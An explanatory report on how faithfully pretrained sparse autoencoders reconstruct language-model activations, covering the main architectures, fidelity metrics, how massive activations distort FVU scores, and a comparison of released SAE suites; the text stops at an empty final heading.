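# How Faithfully Pretrained Sparse Autoencoders Reconstruct Language Model Activations and Recover Their Features

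## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a language model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model. An activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers with no evident meaning. The SAE approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

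In the 1990s, neuroscientists used sparse coding, the mathematical idea behind SAEs, to break natural images into simple parts. In 2023, two groups applied it to small language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, decomposed the activations of a one-layer model at the AI company Anthropic. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked on the open Pythia models and found learned directions that respond only to apostrophes or only to periods. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million learned directions that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations.

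### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically designed layers. The model turns each token into a vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to.

A layer adds to the stream twice, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Its attention module brings in information from other tokens. Its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately, and often supplies stored facts. If h is the residual stream entering the layer, then, leaving out a normalization step,

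h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Since layers only ever add, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that attention modules and MLPs have written so far.

Researchers train SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes the residual stream, which holds accumulated information, from the other two sites, which show what a single component contributes. The model determines the length of each activation vector, which is 512 numbers for the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. A standard SAE covers one site in one layer, so covering all three sites in a 30-layer model takes 90 SAEs.

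### More features than dimensions

Reading an activation's numbers one at a time, the simplest way to interpret it, mostly fails. Bricken and colleagues describe a single neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect interpretable coordinates in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out any axis. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the neighboring weights to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged.

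Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first full account of a possible cause. Their hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents with its own direction in activation space. They trained a tiny network to pass five artificial features through a two-dimensional bottleneck. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

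This is possible because, although a space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, reading along its own direction gives t and reading along either of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are equally active, though, they sum to zero, just as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. That seems plausible for text, since any given passage is about very few of the things a model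 has learned.

If activations are built this way, each one is a sum of a few directions from a list with more directions than the activation has dimensions. Recovering the strength of every direction from the activation alone is impossible in general, but it is often possible when nearly all the strengths are zero, which is the central result of compressed sensing. Here the directions are also unknown and have to be learned from a large sample of activations. This problem is called sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE solves it approximately with relatively little compute.

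All of this rests on the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues stress nobody has established in large language models. They also stress that dictionary learning can return interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. A neuron can respond to several features for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training would therefore favor the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition. There is also evidence that some features, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle in a plane rather than along a single direction.

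### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write x for the activation. The SAE has two parts:

z = ReLU(Ex + b) (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + c (decoder)

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix E and adds a list of biases b. ReLU then replaces every negative result with zero, which gives a list of coefficients z. Each coefficient belongs to one *latent*, a learned unit of the SAE. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which is one column of the matrix D. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's coefficient, sums the results and adds a constant vector c. Its output x̂ is the reconstruction.

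The number of latents is the SAE's *width*, which is normally several times the length of the activation and sometimes far more. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on activations of 512 numbers. Most coefficients should be zero on any one token, and the average number of nonzero coefficients per token is called *L0*.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large sample of activations so as to minimize

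loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

where m is the width. The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, charges for the total size of the coefficients. One would prefer to charge for the number of active latents, but that count stays flat under small changes in the weights and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. A larger λ yields fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction, a trade-off that Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain step by step in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Developers usually also hold every decoder direction to length one. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by halving its coefficients and doubling its directions, with no gain in sparsity.

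The encoder is deliberately simple. Classical methods search for the best coefficients separately for each activation, which is too slow at the scale of a language model. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a strong search procedure might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An encoder with one matrix and a ReLU is roughly as powerful as the model's own MLP layers.

### One activation by hand

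Suppose an SAE of width three receives the activation x = (3, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, every latent have a bias of −0.5, and c be zero.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Direction · x | After the bias | Coefficient after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.6 | −3.1 | 0 |

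Two latents are active. The reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), and the reconstruction error is (3, 1) − (2.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5). The squared length of the error is 0.5, compared with 10 for the activation.

With coefficients of 3 and 1, the same dictionary would reproduce the activation exactly. But with λ = 1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 4 = 4, while the one in the table has a loss of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favors the worse reconstruction. This effect, called shrinkage, is a main reason newer designs dropped the penalty.

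### How the main architectures arrange sparsity

**ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the design just described. It controls L0 only indirectly, through λ, and underestimates the coefficients of latents that are correctly active.

**TopK** SAEs keep the k largest coefficients on each token and set the rest to zero. Because this fixes L0 in advance, Gao and colleagues could drop the L1 penalty and train on squared error alone. In the example above, without the biases and with k = 1, the reconstruction would be (3, 0), which keeps the strong direction at full strength and removes the weak one.

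**BatchTopK** SAEs keep the n × k largest coefficients across a batch of n tokens, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found that it ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. After training, a single fixed cutoff replaces this selection, so a token's coefficients no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

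**JumpReLU** SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged, which avoids shrinkage. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) penalizes the number of active latents directly and estimates the missing gradient from values close to a threshold. Reaching a particular L0 still takes trial and error with λ.

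**Matryoshka** SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, arrange latents in nested blocks. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first block to reconstruct the activation on its own, as must each larger block that contains it, up to the full width. Early latents therefore have to be broadly useful, while later ones can specialize. In an ordinary SAE trained on a model of children's stories, a latent for female words had stopped responding to "Lily" because a separate latent responded to that name. Nesting discourages such gaps but slightly worsens reconstruction.

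An SAE can use fewer latents than its width suggests, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

### Why most researchers download their SAEs

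Training one SAE on a small model takes relatively little compute. Published recipes for a single site in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, use 500 million tokens. Compute grows with scale and coverage, because the language model has to process all the training text to produce the activations, and every further layer, site, width or sparsity level requires another training run. Training the GPT-4 SAE took 40 billion tokens. Shi and colleagues report that one open collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

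Few academic groups can spend that much before starting their own experiment, so most download a pretrained suite, a published set of SAEs covering many layers of one model. They then inherit the developers' choices of site, width, L0 and training text, as well as the SAEs' reconstruction errors.

### Latents, features and two separate questions

Many papers call an SAE's learned units, or latents, "features", but training an SAE does not establish that its latents match features of the language model. A latent is a part of the SAE whose weights anyone can list, whereas a feature is a concept or direction that the language model itself uses, and is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned toward the last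 without committing to it. The developer chooses how many latents an SAE has, so an SAE with 30 million latents is no evidence that the model has 30 million features.

We need to ask separately how much of the activation a pretrained SAE preserves and whether its latents are the model's own features. The training loss directly measures only reconstruction and sparsity. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the recovery of true structure as a separate endpoint.

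The hand-worked example shows that an SAE can reconstruct an activation well without recovering the model's features. Suppose the model uses (1, 0) and (0, 1) as two features. The SAE in the table has found both, but it still leaves an error. A single latent in the direction of (3, 1), with a coefficient of √10 (about 3.16), would reconstruct the activation perfectly while matching neither feature. It would also reduce L0 from 2 to 1 and have a loss of 3.16, lower than the correct pair's 3.5. If the two features often occur together in that proportion, training will tend to favor the merged latent. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything by spreading latents densely through the space, yet reveal no structure.

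Reconstruction is also easier to measure than feature recovery. Anyone with the model and the SAE can compute the reconstruction error on any text. Checking whether the latents match the true features requires a list of those features, which researchers have for artificial data they generated but not for any language model.

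## How is fidelity measured, and when does the score mislead?

Researchers separately measure how closely an SAE's reconstructions match the original activations and how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstructions replace them. An SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Distance from the original activation

Squared error means little on its own, because activations in one model or layer can be many times longer than in another. Most papers therefore divide it by the variance of the activations. With x̄ for the average activation and E for an average over tokens, the *fraction of variance unexplained* is

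FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

and the *explained variance* is 1 − FVU. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that gave x̄ as its output for every token would have an FVU of 1, and a worse one can exceed 1.

FVU counts errors of equal length equally, whichever way they point. Their effects on the language model can be very different. For a small error,

change in loss ≈ g · (x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation. An error perpendicular to g costs almost nothing, while an error of the same length along g does real damage. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on Google DeepMind's suite for the Gemma 2 models, points out this limitation and treats FVU as a secondary measure.

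### Damage to the predictions

A more direct test is *splicing*, which means running the language model, replacing the activation at one site with its reconstruction, and letting the later layers continue from there. The usual yardstick is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Write L(x) for the cross-entropy of the untouched model and L(x̂) for its cross-entropy with the reconstruction spliced in. Then

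delta loss = L(x̂) − L(x)

A delta loss of 0.1 means that the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by about 10%, and a delta loss of 1 means a fall of 63%.

Delta loss depends only on the token that came next, so it can miss changes elsewhere in the prediction. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the first token turns out to be correct. Delta loss is zero, although the model has swapped its second and third choices. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence registers the swap. If p is the original distribution and q the spliced one, then

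KL = Σ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

with the sum running over every token t in the vocabulary. In the example it comes to 0.3 × ln 4, about 0.42. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical and is never negative, whereas a spliced model can have a slightly lower loss than the original by luck.

Gao and colleagues found that squared error closely predicts both KL divergence and delta loss when L0 is fixed and only the width varies. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

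### Why loss recovered is almost always high

A delta loss of 0.2 is hard to judge without knowing what would count as bad. *Loss recovered* supplies a reference point by deleting the activation altogether, that is, by setting it to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the formula as

loss recovered = 1 − ( L(x̂) − L(x) ) / ( L(0) − L(x) )

An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, uses an algebraically equivalent form.

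Loss recovered can be misleadingly high because its baseline is the model with the activation deleted. Deleting the residual stream halfway through a model erases everything the earlier layers computed, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE has a loss of 3, and the model with the activation deleted has a loss of 13. Loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%, but the rise from 2 to 3 is severe. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, goes from 7.4 to 20.1. The baseline loss of 13 is slightly worse than the 12.5 that would result from guessing at random from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

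Gao and colleagues met this problem with their SAE for GPT-4, which scored 98.2% on loss recovered. They also found that a language model would need only 10% of GPT-4's training compute to match the loss of GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* likewise equates splicing with a roughly tenfold cut in training compute. Gao and colleagues prefer this conversion to loss recovered, but it requires a curve relating loss to compute for the model family, which outsiders often lack. The conversion can also make the damage sound worse than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The 10% figure does not mean that the SAE missed 90% of GPT-4's features.

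Loss recovered also cannot be compared across sites. If deleting one attention output raises the loss only from 2 to 2.2, an SAE that raises it to 2.1 scores 50%, although it adds only a tenth as much loss as the SAE that scored 91%. Some authors also change the reference point. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, uses 2 − L(x̂)/L(x), which would give the 91% SAE a score of 50%.

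The measure is still used. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare a new design with three older ones, and *C²R* (2026) reports it next to a score based on KL divergence. Using it does no harm when all the SAEs compared are for the same model and site and are tested on the same text, because L(x) and L(0) are then constants and the ranking is the same as for delta loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows *Gemma Scope* in reporting delta loss and explained variance instead.

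### A larger denominator

Explained variance also depends on a reference point, the variance of the activations, which can be misleadingly large. The February research log describes SAEs with eight active latents per token for the middle layers of two Pythia models. Explained variance was 80.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 96.1% for the 410-million-parameter one, so the larger model's reconstruction looked nearly complete. However, splicing in the reconstructions raised the smaller model's loss by 66% and the larger model's by 76%. The larger model had 3.7 times the squared error per token but 18 times the variance, so its explained variance was higher.

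The comparison of losses is weak evidence because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. In a follow-up with 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the larger model's SAE degraded its model slightly less than the smaller model's SAE did. The calculation of the denominator does not depend on these results, but it does not explain where so much variance comes from.

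### Massive activations

Much of it comes from a few very large numbers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. (Their title uses "activation" for a single number, but elsewhere this report uses it for the whole vector.) In the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is above 2,000 and the median is 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in a short text are this large. They occur at two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first period or line break.

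These entries hardly vary with the text, but the model depends on them. When Sun and colleagues set the four entries to zero at a single layer, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting the entries to their average values instead did not change accuracy. The entries therefore act as constants, which the model stores on tokens with little meaning. Later attention modules attend heavily to those tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

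*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early MLPs. Because layers only add to the residual stream, these activations persist through the middle of the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

A few such tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose one token in a hundred has a spike of length 1,000 in a fixed direction, and the rest of each activation varies by a typical length of 10. The variance along the spike is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, and the variance in all the other directions together is 10², or 100. The spike's direction then holds 99% of the variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves a related result, that one direction must dominate if the first token's vector is much longer than the others.

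### Splitting the score in two

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how massive activations affect SAE scores. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. For each model, they found the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. In the most extreme case, PC1 held 99.9% of the variance.

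Any reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way. If w₁ is the share of the variance along PC1, then

FVU(total) = w₁ × FVU(PC1) + (1 − w₁) × FVU(rest)

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, since errors there are so expensive in training. In these SAEs it contributed less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term and rearranging gives

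FVU(rest) ≈ FVU(total) / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so the factor 1/(1 − w₁) is about 890. The total FVU is 0.00037, meaning the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. But multiplying 0.00037 by 890 gives 0.33, so the SAE misses about a third of the variance in the other 3,583 directions, which must hold nearly everything specific to the text.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
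|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Total FVU can rank models in the wrong order. By this measure, the SAE for Gemma-2-9B is 180 times worse than the one for Qwen-2.5-7B, but it is clearly better outside PC1.

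An SAE has to reproduce PC1 for the language model to work properly, but doing so is weak evidence that it has captured what the text is about. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of Llama-3.1-8B with its overall average, the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6. But when they replaced it with its average at the same position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.6. PC1 in that model therefore carries almost no information beyond the token's position, and the same holds for GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, replacing PC1 with its position average still raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.4.

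The SAEs still reconstruct activations far better than PCA, a simple alternative. For GPT-2, the 64 principal components after PC1 leave 54% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, compared with 14% for the SAE.

The problem depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, PC1 holds 5% of the variance in the token embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. In untrained copies of the same network, PC1 never holds more than about 5%, so its dominance comes from training. The problem also occurs in the image model DINOv2, where Delisle and Tan's SAEs had a total FVU of 1.3% but an FVU of 34% outside PC1.

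### What the released suites look like

Delisle and Tan then applied the same split to SAEs that others had published. For each suite, the table gives one example and the median ratio of the two FVUs over all the SAEs they tested from it.

| Suite and example | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Median ratio for the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16) | 37.1% | 37.8% | 1.02 |
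| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs (layer 8) | 17.7% | 18.2% | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope (Gemma-2-9B, layer 21) | 18.1% | 28.2% | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma-3-1B, layer 13) | 12.4% | 27.4% | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B, layer 18), all tokens | 14.9% | 1,574% | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope (same SAE), without extreme tokens | 27.7% | 28.3% | 1.03 |

For most of these suites, the median published kind of score is close to the corrected one, but the gap is larger in some layers. Gemma Scope's ratio is about 1.05 in early and late layers but reaches 1.25 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, and many researchers work on middle layers. Excluding PC1 also changes comparisons between suites. At similar widths and sparsity, the middle-layer SAE for Gemma-3-1B has roughly half the total FVU of its Gemma-2-2B counterpart, but their FVUs outside PC1 are about equal.

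The low ratios depend heavily on which tokens the evaluation includes. For Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, Delisle and Tan left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations are mainly on the start token, and excluding the first position cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion has almost no effect because other tokens also have massive activations.

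Even the length of the text excerpts affects the score. A released SAE for Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 2.4% on excerpts of 128 tokens and 11.9% on excerpts of about 2,000 tokens. Outside PC1, its FVU was slightly lower on the longer excerpts, at 17.8% compared with 19.4%. Short excerpts contain more first tokens per thousand, so they have more variance along PC1, which makes the total FVU look better.

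OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs normalize every activation to length one before encoding it, so a token with a massive activation counts no more than any other. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 when measured on the normalized activations and 10.9 when measured on the original ones.

Qwen-Scope's developers instead removed activations of extreme length from the training data, without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. In the early and middle layers, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens and lowered the ratio to about 1.03. The SAEs reconstruct these tokens badly because their training data contained nothing like them. In the table's example, however, including the tokens improves the total FVU from 27.7% to 14.9%, because they increase the variance by a larger factor than the error. Anyone who splices a Qwen-Scope SAE into the model should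 leave such tokens untouched. When Delisle and Tan trained their own GPT-2 SAE on filtered data and spliced it in at every token, the loss was 5.3, compared with 4.1 for an SAE trained on all tokens.

### The latents that seem most important

PC1 also distorts a common way of choosing which latents to study. Researchers often delete one latent at a time from the reconstruction, record how much the loss rises, and look at the latents with the largest effects. In seven of the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the top 50 latents by this measure were less reproducible across training runs than the dictionary as a whole. They trained several SAEs on the same data from different seeds, and counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no counterpart in a second run, compared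 with about 27 expected for 50 latents picked at random.

For example, suppose the massive activation is the vector (1,000, 0). One latent with the direction (1, 0) and a coefficient of 1,000 reconstructs it. So do two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and coefficients of about 833 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Infinitely many other pairs would work equally well, and TopK training doesn't favor any of them, so the pair an SAE learns depends on its seed. Deleting one latent of the pair leaves (500, −667) or (500, 667). This gives the activation a large second coordinate that it didn't originally have, and the loss jumps even though the deleted latent didn't represent anything in particular.

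Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 latents of this kind in each model, about 1% of those in use. To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each of the top 50 latents that is perpendicular to PC1. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage.

An L1 penalty favors the single latent over the pair because it penalizes the total size of the coefficients, which is 1,000 for the single latent and 1,667 for the pair. Adding a small L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top-50 latents that recur from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Plain ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored at least 95% in all eight models tested. Designers had dropped the penalty because it causes shrinkage, and TopK, BatchTopK and Delisle and Tan's variant of JumpReLU all show the problem in the models where PC1 dominates.

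However, much of the instability in GPT-2 comes from setting the latent to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced its coefficient with another of its own nonzero values, leaving the SAE unchanged, 83% of the top 50 latents recurred. The same procedure gave only 28% in Pythia-1.4B. In the two Gemma 2 models, where PC1 is less dominant, around 90% of the top latents recurred even with zeroing.

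### Taking the direction out

Delisle and Tan's fix, which they call bypass, removes PC1 from each activation before passing it to the SAE. They compute PC1 once from the training data, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on the remainder. When the SAE runs inside the language model, they add the component back to the SAE's output so that later layers still receive the signal they depend on.

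In the models with the problem, the share of top-50 latents that recur rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside PC1 improved in every model, most of all in Qwen-2.5-7B, where FVU fell from 33.0% to 21.8% and delta loss fell by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the relative reduction in FVU was 0.8–4.9%, and delta loss fell by at most 11%. Part of the gain comes from latents that are no longer needed to reconstruct PC1. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents to reconstruct PC1.

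The bypassed component gives the SAE an extra number without using one of its latents. Delisle and Tan tested whether this explained the improvement by cutting the SAE to 63 latents, and between 68% and 99% of the improvement remained in the four models they tested.

Even with bypass, the reconstruction still misses between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of latents recur across seeds, with or without bypass. Bypass also requires training a new SAE, so it doesn't help people who want to use a downloaded one. For existing SAEs, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding latents that point even slightly along PC1 from the importance ranking. This removes at most 4% of latents, and 78% to 96% of the new top 50 recur across seeds. It doesn't change the reconstruction, so users of a released suite still need to compute the FVU outside PC1 to know how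 good the reconstruction is.

Whitening rescales the activations so that all directions have similar variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, it reduced the error outside PC1 about as much as bypass did, but it more than doubled the total error.

### Three measures of latent quality

All the scores so far measure the reconstruction as a whole. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient", and their benchmark includes several tests of the latents themselves.

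**Automated interpretability** measures whether a short description can predict when a latent is active. A language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. Using only that description, a judge then predicts which of a set of new passages activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every "stop" received a high score in an earlier version of the test.

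**Sparse probing** tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment. The researcher picks the k latents whose average coefficients differ most between examples with and without the concept, then trains a simple linear classifier on them. Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1, where high accuracy means a single latent tracks the concept. The test covers only concepts that people have labeled.

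**Causal editing** measures whether changing a few latents changes one thing in the model's behavior and leaves the rest alone. In the RAVEL test, the researcher copies the values of selected latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris" and lets the model continue. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change and how well it avoids side effects.

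Better fidelity does not consistently improve these measures. With bypass, Delisle and Tan's interpretability scores for the top latents rose in GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. In an editing test, they tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked in 38% of cases with bypass and in 32% when they kept the original SAE and only excluded the latents aligned with PC1.

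## How well do the released suites reconstruct?

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, the oldest of the five main SAE suites, in 2024, and researchers still use it as a baseline. Later that year, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) covered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extended DeepMind's work to the Gemma 3 models.

Alibaba's researchers produced two suites for Qwen models in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers base models, which are trained only to continue text. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. As of June 2026, its developers had promised to release the weights but had not yet done so.

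| Suite | Language models | Layers and sites | Widths | L0 | Design | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | Every layer; residual stream, attention, MLP | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B); up to 1M at a few layers | Several for each width | JumpReLU | Text like Gemma 1's pretraining data, 4–16 billion tokens |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer; the same three sites | 32K, 128K | k on average | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | SlimPajama (public) |
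| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Every layer; the same three sites | 16K, 256K; also 64K and 1M at four layers | 10, 100; at four layers 10, 50, 150 | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer; residual stream only | 32K to 128K, depending on the model | 50, 100 | TopK | Alibaba's own pretraining data |
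| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B; part of 8B | Every layer and three sites; for 8B, residual stream in layers 0–8 | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu (public), 5–9 billion tokens |

### What a user can choose

Gemma Scope's main release has more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 if each sparsity level is counted separately. Qwen-Scope has 544, two for each of the 272 layers in its seven models. Llama Scope has 256, but 64 are transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input rather than reconstruct an activation.

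Each site has a much smaller choice of SAEs. Most layers in Gemma Scope 2 have SAEs in two widths and at two values of L0. Only four layers per model, roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through, have a fuller set, and the SAEs with a million latents cover only the residual stream.

Some of the available comparisons also change two things at once. For the two mixture-of-experts models in Qwen-Scope, which send each token through only part of the network, the 32K SAEs have an L0 of 50 and the 128K SAEs have an L0 of 100. If the wider SAE reconstructs better, a user cannot tell whether that is because it has more latents or because more of them are active. In Gemma Scope, the 16K SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and all the others on 8 billion, so moving from 16K to the next width also doubles the training data.

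The suites reach their L0 in different ways. He and colleagues trained with exactly k active latents per token, then replaced that rule with a threshold that leaves k active on average over the training text. On other kinds of text the average can differ, so users need to measure L0 on their own data. McDougall and colleagues changed the JumpReLU loss so that it aims at a target T:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (2/T) (L0 − T)²

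The older penalty, λ × L0, always pushes toward fewer active latents, whereas the new one pushes the number toward T from above or below. This makes it easier to give SAEs in different layers the same L0, and their reconstruction errors are hard to compare when L0 differs.

### The developers' own figures

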